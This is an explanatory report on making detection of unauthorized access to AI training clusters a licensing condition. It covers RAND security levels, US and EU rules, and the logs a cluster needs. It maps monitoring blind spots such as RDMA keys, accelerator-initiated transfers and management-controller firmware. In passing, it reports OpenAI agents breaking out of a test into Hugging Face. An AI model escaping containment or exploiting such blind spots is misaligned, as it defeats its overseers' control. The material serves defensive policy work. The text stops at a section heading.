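# Detecting Unauthorized Access to AI Training Infrastructure as a Condition of a License

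## The assets, the attackers and what a license would add

Detecting unauthorized access to AI training infrastructure means noticing when a person or program tries, without permission, to reach the computers on which a developer trains an AI model, or the files that the training produces. Most of the methods come from ordinary cybersecurity, but the asset is less ordinary, because months of computing produce a file and anyone who copies it has the product. Some former security officials therefore argue that governments should require developers to protect it. One way to do this is to require a license to train or release a model, and some of the license's conditions could concern detection.

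### From training cluster to inference server

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they are stored in a file. A developer produces them on a training cluster, which consists of connected accelerators (chips built for this kind of arithmetic), servers, storage and management systems. At intervals the cluster saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and often other training state, so that training can resume after a hardware fault. Checkpoints go into a store, and engineers load them from there onto other machines. Evaluation servers run the model so that staff can test what it can do. Research machines fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower data. Inference servers run the finished model for its users.

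*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the source of much of this field's vocabulary, lists five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public access through an online interface, and installation at a separate organization that runs the model itself. Each environment can hold its own copy of the weights. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected developers to scale that back.

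A company can cancel a stolen password, but it can't cancel stolen weights. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two more things to use them. One is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights themselves. The other is computing power to run the model, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). By comparison, training from scratch reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

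The developer's safeguards do not protect a stolen copy either. A thief can strip out the safety training, as Thiergart points out, and no company sees what the thief then asks of the model. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, are in a similar position. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, called their safeguards "effectively meaningless". *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the point, about export law, that a developer's control over its model ends at publication. Theft also ends that control, but without the developer's consent. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

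The size of model weights helps a defender. RAND assumed that weight files run to terabytes and are growing, and a transfer that large is hard to hide. Security staff call data that leaves a protected environment "egress" and the unauthorized copying of data out of it "exfiltration". The ideas behind a model, such as training techniques and design know-how, are much harder to monitor. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied RAND's method to these ideas in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* and noted that some can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A rule about monitoring egress can therefore help a good deal in protecting weights but only a little in protecting ideas.

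### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" classes (OC1 to OC5) based on the resources behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), which is the protection a system needs to stop attacks of that class.

| Class and level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Hobbyist; untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
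| OC2, SL2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3, SL3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spy, disgruntled employee | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with real access | Up to $1 million |
| OC4, SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million |
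| OC5, SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The step from OC3 to OC4 is larger than the budgets suggest. A state has legal cover, the ability to intercept communications, and tools it has already paid for, so one more operation costs little. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. Developers appear to take the threat seriously. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that they are recruiting from the intelligence services to counter it.

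RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories are familiar kinds of network intrusion: running unauthorized code, using stolen credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance through a forgotten second copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four cover wiretaps and leaked electromagnetic signals, physical entry (up to armed break-in), tampering with suppliers, and recruiting, extorting or planting staff. RAND found evidence that the vast majority of the 38 vectors have been used in practice. Eight appeared feasible for states but not for the three weaker classes of attacker.

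The variety of these attack routes limits what any detector can do. Using a stolen credential leaves a login record, and copying data in bulk creates network traffic, but a wiretap outside the building may leave no trace on the developer's systems. RAND also warns that strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for a gap in another.

### Security levels, and where developers stand

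A control is a single security requirement, such as reviewing logs or limiting egress. RAND describes each level by a set of controls that includes those of the levels below it. The definitions are deliberately hedged. An SL3 system can "likely" stop OC3 attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page on a group set up to change that, also puts SL5 beyond current best practice.

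RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 controls were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a legislator who wrote "SL4" into a statute would be using them for a purpose RAND disclaimed.

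Outsiders nevertheless use the security levels (SLs) to grade developers. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 task force, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few starting on SL4 measures and some well behind. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. A forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. It considered Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible, though DeepMind gave no justification, but called xAI's claim to withstand motivated non-state thieves very implausible.

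Later estimates are a little higher. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It cites Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which describes limits on egress bandwidth and an SL4 measure that lets only approved programs run. Anthropic enforces the bandwidth limits in the network, though, while SL4 calls for enforcing them in hardware. The essay found less public detail about OpenAI.

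In December 2026 the Financial Times reported security assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the account, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying on the record that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, an article in a minor technology outlet. Faisal adds that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had put state attackers with novel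 exploits "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

The rise from SL2 to about SL3 in a year and a half may reflect real improvement or just different judges. None of these sources goes through a developer's controls one by one, so a reader cannot tell which. They do agree that no leading developer can reliably stop a capable state. Anthropic's objection applies to any outsider, since a rating made without access to the systems is partly guesswork. An inspector with legal powers would have that access.

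### Prevention and detection

Prevention, such as encryption or a login that requires a physical key, makes an unauthorized act fail. Detection alerts somebody to the act, whether or not it fails. An access attempt here means anything a person or program does to gain access without authorization, successful or not. The program may be an AI model, and Thiergart wants developers to treat their own models as a new kind of insider threat.

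Intrusion detection means collecting and analyzing records of activity to notice access attempts and break-ins. Machines, networks and accounts produce these records, called telemetry, about their own activity. Software picks out suspicious events and raises alerts. A team called the security operations center watches the alerts, investigates them and starts the response. Two measures of performance are the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events flagged as suspicious, and dwell time, which is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery.

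Even a developer with excellent prevention needs detection. Starting at SL3, RAND tells defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. Attackers may hold a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about, or they may have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. Insiders are harder still to stop, because a researcher with permission to load a checkpoint passes every preventive check. Theft by such a researcher can be detected only through a departure from the normal pattern of work.

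Layered defenses need detection too. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Layers delay an attacker, but an OC5 team has years to get through them if nobody is monitoring. The delay is useful only if someone detects a breach of the first layer while the others still hold.

However, the record of detection against strong attackers is poor. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national security interviewees said that the public never hears of the great majority of top-level state attacks. This is both an argument for better detection and a reason to doubt that a legal duty to "detect intrusions" would lead licensees to detect the ones that matter most.

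Detection saves the weights only if the developer notices the copying and cuts the connection before the copy is finished. An intruder copying a two-terabyte checkpoint would need about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but more than eighteen days at ten megabits per second. If the copying sets off an alert at midnight and an analyst reads it at nine, the faster copy is already complete, while the slower one can still be stopped. Late discovery cannot bring the weights back, but it lets the developer close the hole and warn the government that someone else now has the model. Any duty to detect therefore needs a duty to respond within a time limit, and slower egress makes that limit easier to meet.

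### What makes a license different

A license is permission that someone must have by law before training, deploying or exporting a model. A government can refuse, suspend or withdraw it. A license condition is a requirement that the holder must meet or risk losing that permission. Several weaker instruments resemble a license. Registration requires a developer to identify itself and its models, but not to get approval before proceeding. A reporting duty requires a developer to tell an authority about certain events. A developer that fails to report may be fined but keeps the right to train. A procurement condition binds only companies that want to sell to the government. A voluntary standard applies only to those who adopt it, and they can abandon it whenever they choose.

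*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes, in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and outlines four options for AI. The option closest to a license is a set of standards under a new statute. A developer of a high-risk model would register it and assess itself, an agency would assign a risk tier, and the developer would submit a security plan for review, approval and inspection. Audits and government penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in) would follow. Penalties would escalate to suspension of operations. The other three options are to make security a condition of federal use, to create an industry certificate, and to let companies regulate themselves with government help.

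Mitch and colleagues rate the statutory option highest for security and likely compliance, and worst for the burden on industry. These ratings are judgments based on case studies and interviews, since nobody has yet compared the four options in practice. Their direction is plausible, though, and the case for the statutory option is stronger because theft of model weights can't be undone. A fine comes after the weights have been stolen, while a licensing authority can act earlier, such as when it finds that nobody reads the security alerts. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser quoted by Gupta, says the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

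The objection is partly that overly strict requirements could slow innovation and shut out small firms, as Mitch and colleagues acknowledge. Another part is that a sanction as heavy as losing a license needs a rule whose breach an inspector can prove. According to RAND, a company can follow a flexible framework and still be insecure, while a prescriptive framework can draw attention away from the company's actual weaknesses. If the rule is "detect state-sponsored intruders", an inspector cannot tell a cluster with no intruders from one whose intruders nobody has noticed. "Record every read of a checkpoint" is easy to inspect, but a developer could comply without anyone ever looking at the records. The practical question for a lawmaker is which duties to detect unauthorized access are precise enough for developers to follow, and checkable enough for regulators to enforce, to be conditions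 for training or releasing a model.

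## Laws, bills and export licenses that set security conditions

As of early December 2026, no American statute requires a developer to hold a license before it trains or releases a model, though several bills would change that. Published accounts of these bills mostly discuss what users could do with a model and seldom mention theft. Duties that an inspector could check are easier to find in export rules and in a voluntary European code.

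### The bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress: Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act (so far a discussion draft) and a revised FRONTIER Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the review to the National Security Agency (NSA) instead, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Rep. Pramila Jayapal wants the government to charter AI companies much as it charters national banks, according to *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

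| Proposal | Trigger | Permission at stake | Security of weights | Result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Release | Not mentioned by Hashim and colleagues | No approval, so no release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal or external deployment | Both kinds of deployment | Not mentioned by Hashim and colleagues | Blocked release, civil penalties, emergency halt |
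| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, plus size thresholds | None in advance | Named in the bill | Daily fines; emergency suspension in extreme cases |
| American AI Security Act | First release, or deployment after a substantial modification | Release | Not mentioned by MeriTalk | In general, no release until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations |
| National AI Charter Act (framework) | Operating as an AI company; releasing a high-risk system | Both | Not mentioned by Broadband Breakfast | No right to operate, or no release |

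MONITOR comes closest to a full license, because nobody could release a covered model without approval. Schiff introduced it on December 3. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Their comparison doesn't mention weight security in any of the three bills, but this is weak evidence that the bills lack such clauses, since the July version of FRONTIER has one.

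The SAFE AI Act, from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would apply earlier, before a developer deployed a model even internally, for use by its own staff and systems. Government evaluators would test the model, which would have to meet government standards. CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. These powers are probably broad enough for a regulator to require monitoring of the weights too, but a court might read "safety standards" more narrowly. Adding one sentence to the bill would settle the question. The sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The emergency authority would start almost immediately,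 but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July by Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, explicitly addresses model weights. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (the arithmetic steps of training). The security duty applies to "large" developers, which have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the previous three years. They must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" and explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which include unauthorized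 access to the weights.

These clauses do not mention logs, alerts or egress. A developer could therefore comply by describing modest security and practicing it. To prevent this, the bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security issue minimum requirements for each part of the framework within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. The Under Secretary could require developers to record every read of a checkpoint, and could revise that requirement when attackers change their methods. Leaving such technical rules to a regulator is probably sensible, but it means the bill does not specify how much detection developers would have to do. The draft that preceded FRONTIER in June would have required studies of the security of model weights and data centers, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. A regulator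 would need such studies to write good minimum requirements.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan puts the fine for breaking these duties at up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill licenses only the private organizations that assess developers, so developers themselves have no license that could be revoked. The closest equivalent is an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. Violating an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day.

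Such an order requires a present or impending catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Poor security could count in principle, because the bill's definition covers a developer's storage of a model as well as its use. An ongoing attempt to steal a model that can help build biological weapons might meet the test, but a security team ignoring its alerts almost certainly would not. FRONTIER thus provides fines for weak monitoring and suspension for impending catastrophe, but not the power a licensing authority would want to stop a training run until someone is reading the alerts.

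In November Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the bill that would let more protective state laws survive, but the full text had not appeared by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as having no binding federal safety standards, so it is unclear whether the July minimum requirements remain. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models after OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. A duty to contain a model would be hard to meet without monitoring what leaves the cluster, and that monitoring could also help against theft.

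The NSA knows a great deal about foreign hackers, but Gottheimer's bill would have it review the capabilities of AI models instead. Developers would give the agency access to a model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would then look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. That default protects companies from a slow agency, but if Congress added a security condition to the review, a developer with poor monitoring could pass because the NSA was short of staff.

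Jayapal's framework, which has not yet been introduced as a bill, would require AI companies to hold charters. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need one from Congress, and smaller companies would need one from a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, and executives would have to certify safety and compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury. A security condition would fit easily into this certification, because a statement that the company logged every access to its weights is either true or false. However, the framework does not define "AI company", so it is not yet clear who would need a charter.

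Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a Republican president (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

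That president's own policy is officially voluntary. Executive Order 14409, of June 2, directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The relevant section does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it covers security.

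### Export law as a working license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, already uses export licenses to control shipments of advanced chips to many countries.

In September 2024 BIS created the Data Center Validated End User program for data centers outside the United States. An operator could apply for a standing approval and then receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. The application had to describe the site's physical security, such as guards and locks, and its logical security, such as accounts and networks. The operator also had to accept on-site reviews by American officials, a right of access that outside graders of AI developers lack. If the operator broke the terms, BIS could revoke the approval. Revocation stops future shipments, but the chips already on site can keep running.

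The AI Diffusion rule, which BIS published in January 2025, set a more exact standard. It required companies that wanted its broad approvals for overseas data centers to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest security baseline for commercial cloud services that hold unclassified federal data. That baseline includes controls on logging and continuous monitoring, so an assessor could check detection item by item. The rule also required developers to get a license before sending abroad the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, although exceptions covered many transfers by trusted companies and to allied countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect.

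The rule's control on model weights mattered only for lawful transfers, such as a developer copying a model to its own servers in another country, because thieves do not apply for export licenses. The rule's security baseline addressed theft by making the receiving site harder to steal from and more likely to detect a theft. Neither provision covered a US cluster whose chips and weights never left the country, and this is the main weakness of export law as a model for domestic licensing.

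In June 2026 the administration used export law in a new way. The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, reports that the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on June 12, ten days after the order that disclaimed licensing, and that the public lost access to them. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) independently confirms that controls on the two models existed and reports that the administration lifted them around the start of July. The Center connects the episode to Mythos's ability to find and exploit security flaws but does not report any condition about how Anthropic guards its weights.

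OpenAI soon had a similar experience without a formal order. On June 26 it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing regime with no explicit basis in statute. That description seems fair for model releases. An official with this much influence could also tell a company to fix its monitoring before launch. But other developers can't prepare for a condition that isn't published, and neither Congress nor a court can easily check whether officials apply it evenly.

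### Duties in force without a license

Security duties that aren't tied to a license are more common. Nearly all the state and international regimes that CSIS examined in *Toward a Federal Framework* require safety frameworks, risk assessments, and security measures such as protecting model weights and systems against unauthorized access. They differ mainly in how much detail they give.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets no minimum standard for security. It defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations that FRONTIER uses. Revenue matters only in the definition of a "large frontier developer", as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, and the threshold there is $500 million a year. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer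 by people inside or outside the company. FRONTIER's wording is nearly the same but omits the reference to insiders. The ordinary sanction under SB 53 is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general can seek, and no California official can stop a training run because the developer reviews its logs too rarely.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These laws at least let the state enforce what a developer promises in its framework. If the framework includes round-the-clock monitoring of access to weights and nobody is on duty at night, the developer has broken the law. Careful company lawyers will therefore keep frameworks vague, so the effect of these duties will depend on what state officials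 accept as adequate. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements its law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is much like taking away a license, although providers need no approval to enter the European market.

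The detail is in the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory first sets a "security goal", which specifies the attackers that its defenses should stop and has to include insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. It then adopts the protections listed in an appendix or others that achieve the same objectives. Several of them are detection duties in the strict sense:

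- Keep a secure register of every device and location that holds the weights.
- Monitor access to those devices, with an alert when someone copies weights to a device outside the company's management.
- Run intrusion detection or similar tools across networks and devices.
- Have a security team watch the alerts and respond to them.

An inspector could check each item with records and a few interviews, but could not check "adequate cybersecurity" that way. The security goal is weaker because the required minimum does not cover state attackers. A signatory can choose a goal that leaves out the attackers in RAND's two highest classes and still follow the Code, unless the Commission objects that the model's capabilities call for more. The Code also exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, which is reasonable because stealing such a model gains the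 thief very little.

### When the condition takes hold

A license to release a model comes late in development, after the weights could already have been stolen. The first checkpoint exists soon after training starts, and each later one is closer to the finished model. Suppose training takes four months, internal testing takes two more, and the NSA then uses both of its 30-day periods under Gottheimer's bill. The developer will have held valuable weights for most of eight months before anyone decides on release. If someone copied them in month five, refusing the license would stop the developer from releasing the model to customers but would not affect the stolen copy.

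A release license can still affect what developers do during training. The regulator could ask every applicant for access records covering the whole training run, and a developer that expects this request will keep them from the first day. But if evidence of a theft could block the launch, managers would have a reason not to look hard for it. The regulator can reduce this risk by refusing approval for missing records or ignored alerts, but not for a theft that the developer found and disclosed.

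Earlier American proposals differed on when their requirements would apply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed licensing before a Senate panel in May 2023, and Sens. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a licensing framework that September. The version published by Blumenthal's office made a license depend on programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, but did not list security. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created no license, but it required companies that were training very large models, or planning to, to tell the government how they protected the training process and the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In April 2024, four senators led by Mitt Romney proposed requiring notice and cybersecurity standards for training and a license for deployment. California's SB 1047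 would have required protection against sophisticated attackers before training began, but Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that tied deployment to a federal evaluation program.

The Romney proposal and SB 1047 put their requirements in a better order for protecting weights, but some current instruments also apply before release. SAFE's review, for example, comes before internal deployment, though after most of the training. Internal use carries real risk. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill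 Switch Bill* (2026). It therefore would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model.

FRONTIER and SB 53 both count a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a large enough model. FRONTIER then gives a company that newly qualifies as a large developer 90 days to produce its framework, a period that could cover much of its first big run. The bill's definition of a frontier model also refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a checkpoint from halfway through a run may not have reached that threshold. A developer could argue that the security duty did not yet cover that checkpoint, even though a thief might find it nearly as useful as the final version. Drafters can remove this ambiguity by covering every checkpoint from a run that the developer plans to take past the threshold. Companies can apply such a rule because they have to reserve the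 computing power in advance.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would intervene earliest, making companies suspend advanced development until regulators had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause, but his outline for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments before training, as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. This is the company's own account, and it does not separate the two purposes. Still, it suggests that a leading developer can delay a major training run partly for security and stay in business, which weakens the claim that any check before training would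 be ruinous.

An inspector who visits before training can check whether the logging works and whether the network limits egress, but not whether anyone will respond to an alert at night ten weeks into the run. The permission therefore has to continue through the run, with visits during it and a power to suspend. A regulator might hesitate to use that power because an idle cluster costs its owner a great deal every day. Smaller steps, such as freezing all copying out of the checkpoint store while training continues, would be easier to order and would protect the weights more directly.

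A regulator could license the training cluster, roughly as the Data Center Validated End User program approved a site before its chips arrived. A single approval would cover successive training runs and spare the regulator from deciding which experiments count as new models. But copies of the weights leave the cluster, and an attacker will look for the one with the weakest protection. The European Code handles this better because its security commitment follows the weights throughout the model's life, until the developer publishes or securely deletes them. To enforce such a condition, an authority would need to know at any moment where every copy is and who has opened it.

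## What a training cluster must record

An investigator has to combine records from different parts of the cluster to find out where every copy of the weights is and who has opened it, because no single log shows all of this. A careful intruder looks for a part of the cluster that produces no records.

### Layer by layer

For detection, dividing a high-performance computer into seven layers is more useful than using the few broad zones in guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. In the table, the host is the server that houses the accelerators and runs an ordinary operating system. The job scheduler is the program that accepts jobs from staff and assigns them to machines. A management controller is a small separate computer inside each server that lets administrators control the server remotely.

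| Layer | Normal activity during a training run | Records that show an access attempt | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities and credentials | Staff log in from known devices; automated accounts repeat a few tasks | Failed and successful logins, new keys, changed permissions | The person behind a shared or automated account |
| Job scheduler and management systems | A few very large jobs run for weeks and restart after faults | Who submitted each job, which program, which machines; changed settings | What the program did once it had started |
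| Host operating system | The same programs run on every machine | New programs, administrator commands, new connections | Reads of individual files; transfers that bypass the operating system |
| Management controllers and firmware | Sensor readings, an occasional restart | Controller logins, remote console sessions, firmware changes | Any copy of these records outside the controller |
| Accelerator network | The same machines exchange similar amounts of data at every step | Connections to machines outside the job; unusual totals | Individual reads and writes of memory |
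| Checkpoint storage | Large writes at fixed intervals, few reads | Each read, with account, machine and size | The real user, when many machines share one storage account |
| Physical access | Technicians replace failed parts | Badge, door and camera records | What a person with a valid badge did to a server |

The scheduler's record makes the other records easier to interpret because it shows what each machine is supposed to be doing. A server may open a checkpoint because the scheduler has just restarted a run there, but if the server has no assigned job, somebody should find out why it is reading weights. An intruder would also want to control the scheduler because it can start a program on thousands of machines at once. Job names are poor evidence because anyone who submits a job can choose its name. A better record includes a hash of the program, which is a short fingerprint that changes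 if anybody alters the code.

For SL3 and above, RAND recommends that developers frequently compare machines with a "gold image", a reference copy of the correct configuration. This can expose an intruder's software even if no log recorded its installation.

RAND asks for a log of all physical access at SL4. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the SL5 task force, goes further and calls for interlocking doors at every entrance, motion detectors inside, at least two authorized people present at all times, and a log of everything an escorted visitor does. Guards would have to respond to an alarm within five or fifteen minutes, depending on how staff store the sensitive material. Cameras and electronic locks are also computers, and RAND cites activists who got into the live feeds and archives of hundreds of thousands of security cameras.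 The record should therefore include logins to the camera system.

### Why office monitoring fits badly

A company usually protects its office computers with an agent, a program on each machine that reports which programs run, which files they open and which connections they make. The agent gets this information from the operating system. On a training cluster, much of the data never passes through the operating system.

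In ordinary networking, the operating system handles all the data and often copies it several times. At hundreds of gigabits per second, this work can become a bottleneck for training, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026), so clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA). A program registers a region of its machine's memory and receives a key for it. Any other machine with the key and the address can then read or write that region through the network cards, without involving the first machine's processor. The region may be in an accelerator's memory, which holds the weights during training.

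An RDMA key grants access as a login would, but nobody checks who is using it. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) warns that someone with a stolen key can copy data at high speed without being detected, because RDMA operations skip the checks that software would make.

Newer accelerators can start transfers themselves. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) explains that the accelerator prepares a request in memory and then writes to a "doorbell", a register on the network card that starts the transfer. These writes look like any other memory operation. Vendors' tools report only totals for each network card, so an administrator may learn that a card sent three terabytes but not which program sent them.

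SigmaTrace recovers the missing detail by putting ordinary memory in the doorbell's place, recording each request that arrives there and forwarding it to the real card. Its host-side tracing slowed a standard data exchange by 1.3 percent on 128 accelerators and by less than 2 percent on 1,024. However, Baydamirli and Unat built it to tune performance. It loads along with the program it traces, so an intruder could start a program without it. It also matches records from different machines only after the run has finished.

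Even small slowdowns are expensive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that every training step waits for the slowest accelerator. An agent that delays one machine therefore delays them all. A 2 percent slowdown would add more than two days to a four-month run. Two percent of the $78 million that GPT-4's training reportedly cost would be about $1.6 million. A leading developer can afford that, but the expense gives engineers a reason to switch the agent off.

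Monitoring built to find faults also has gaps. *SysOM-AI* (2026) describes a system that runs on the hosts during production training and reliably detects stalled accelerators. The system detects RDMA network problems only as slow exchanges and can't find the cause without extra instruments. It also misses processes that are waiting for slow storage reads, a delay that somebody copying checkpoints in bulk could cause.

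Management controllers operate below the software that would monitor them. A controller lets an administrator restart the server, open its console and read its logs, according to iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*, and it keeps working when the server is shut down. The NSA warns that attackers can use the controller's firmware, its built-in software, to control a server while bypassing traditional security tools. Monitoring software on the operating system may therefore report nothing unusual while an intruder controls the machine. CISA (2023), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, adds that operators often overlook the controllers' passwords, firmware updates and separation from other networks. Records of controller activity have to come from the controllers and the network that connects them.

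Some attacks run no code on the victim's host. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes earlier work in which a neighboring machine copied an accelerator's memory during idle moments on the link between accelerator and host. Confidential computing, hardware that shields a running program from other software, restricts who can read the weights in that memory but leaves them unencrypted. *CloakLM* studies servers that run finished models in shared data centers. A dedicated training cluster has fewer neighbors, so this attack is probably less likely there.

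### Monitoring from outside the host

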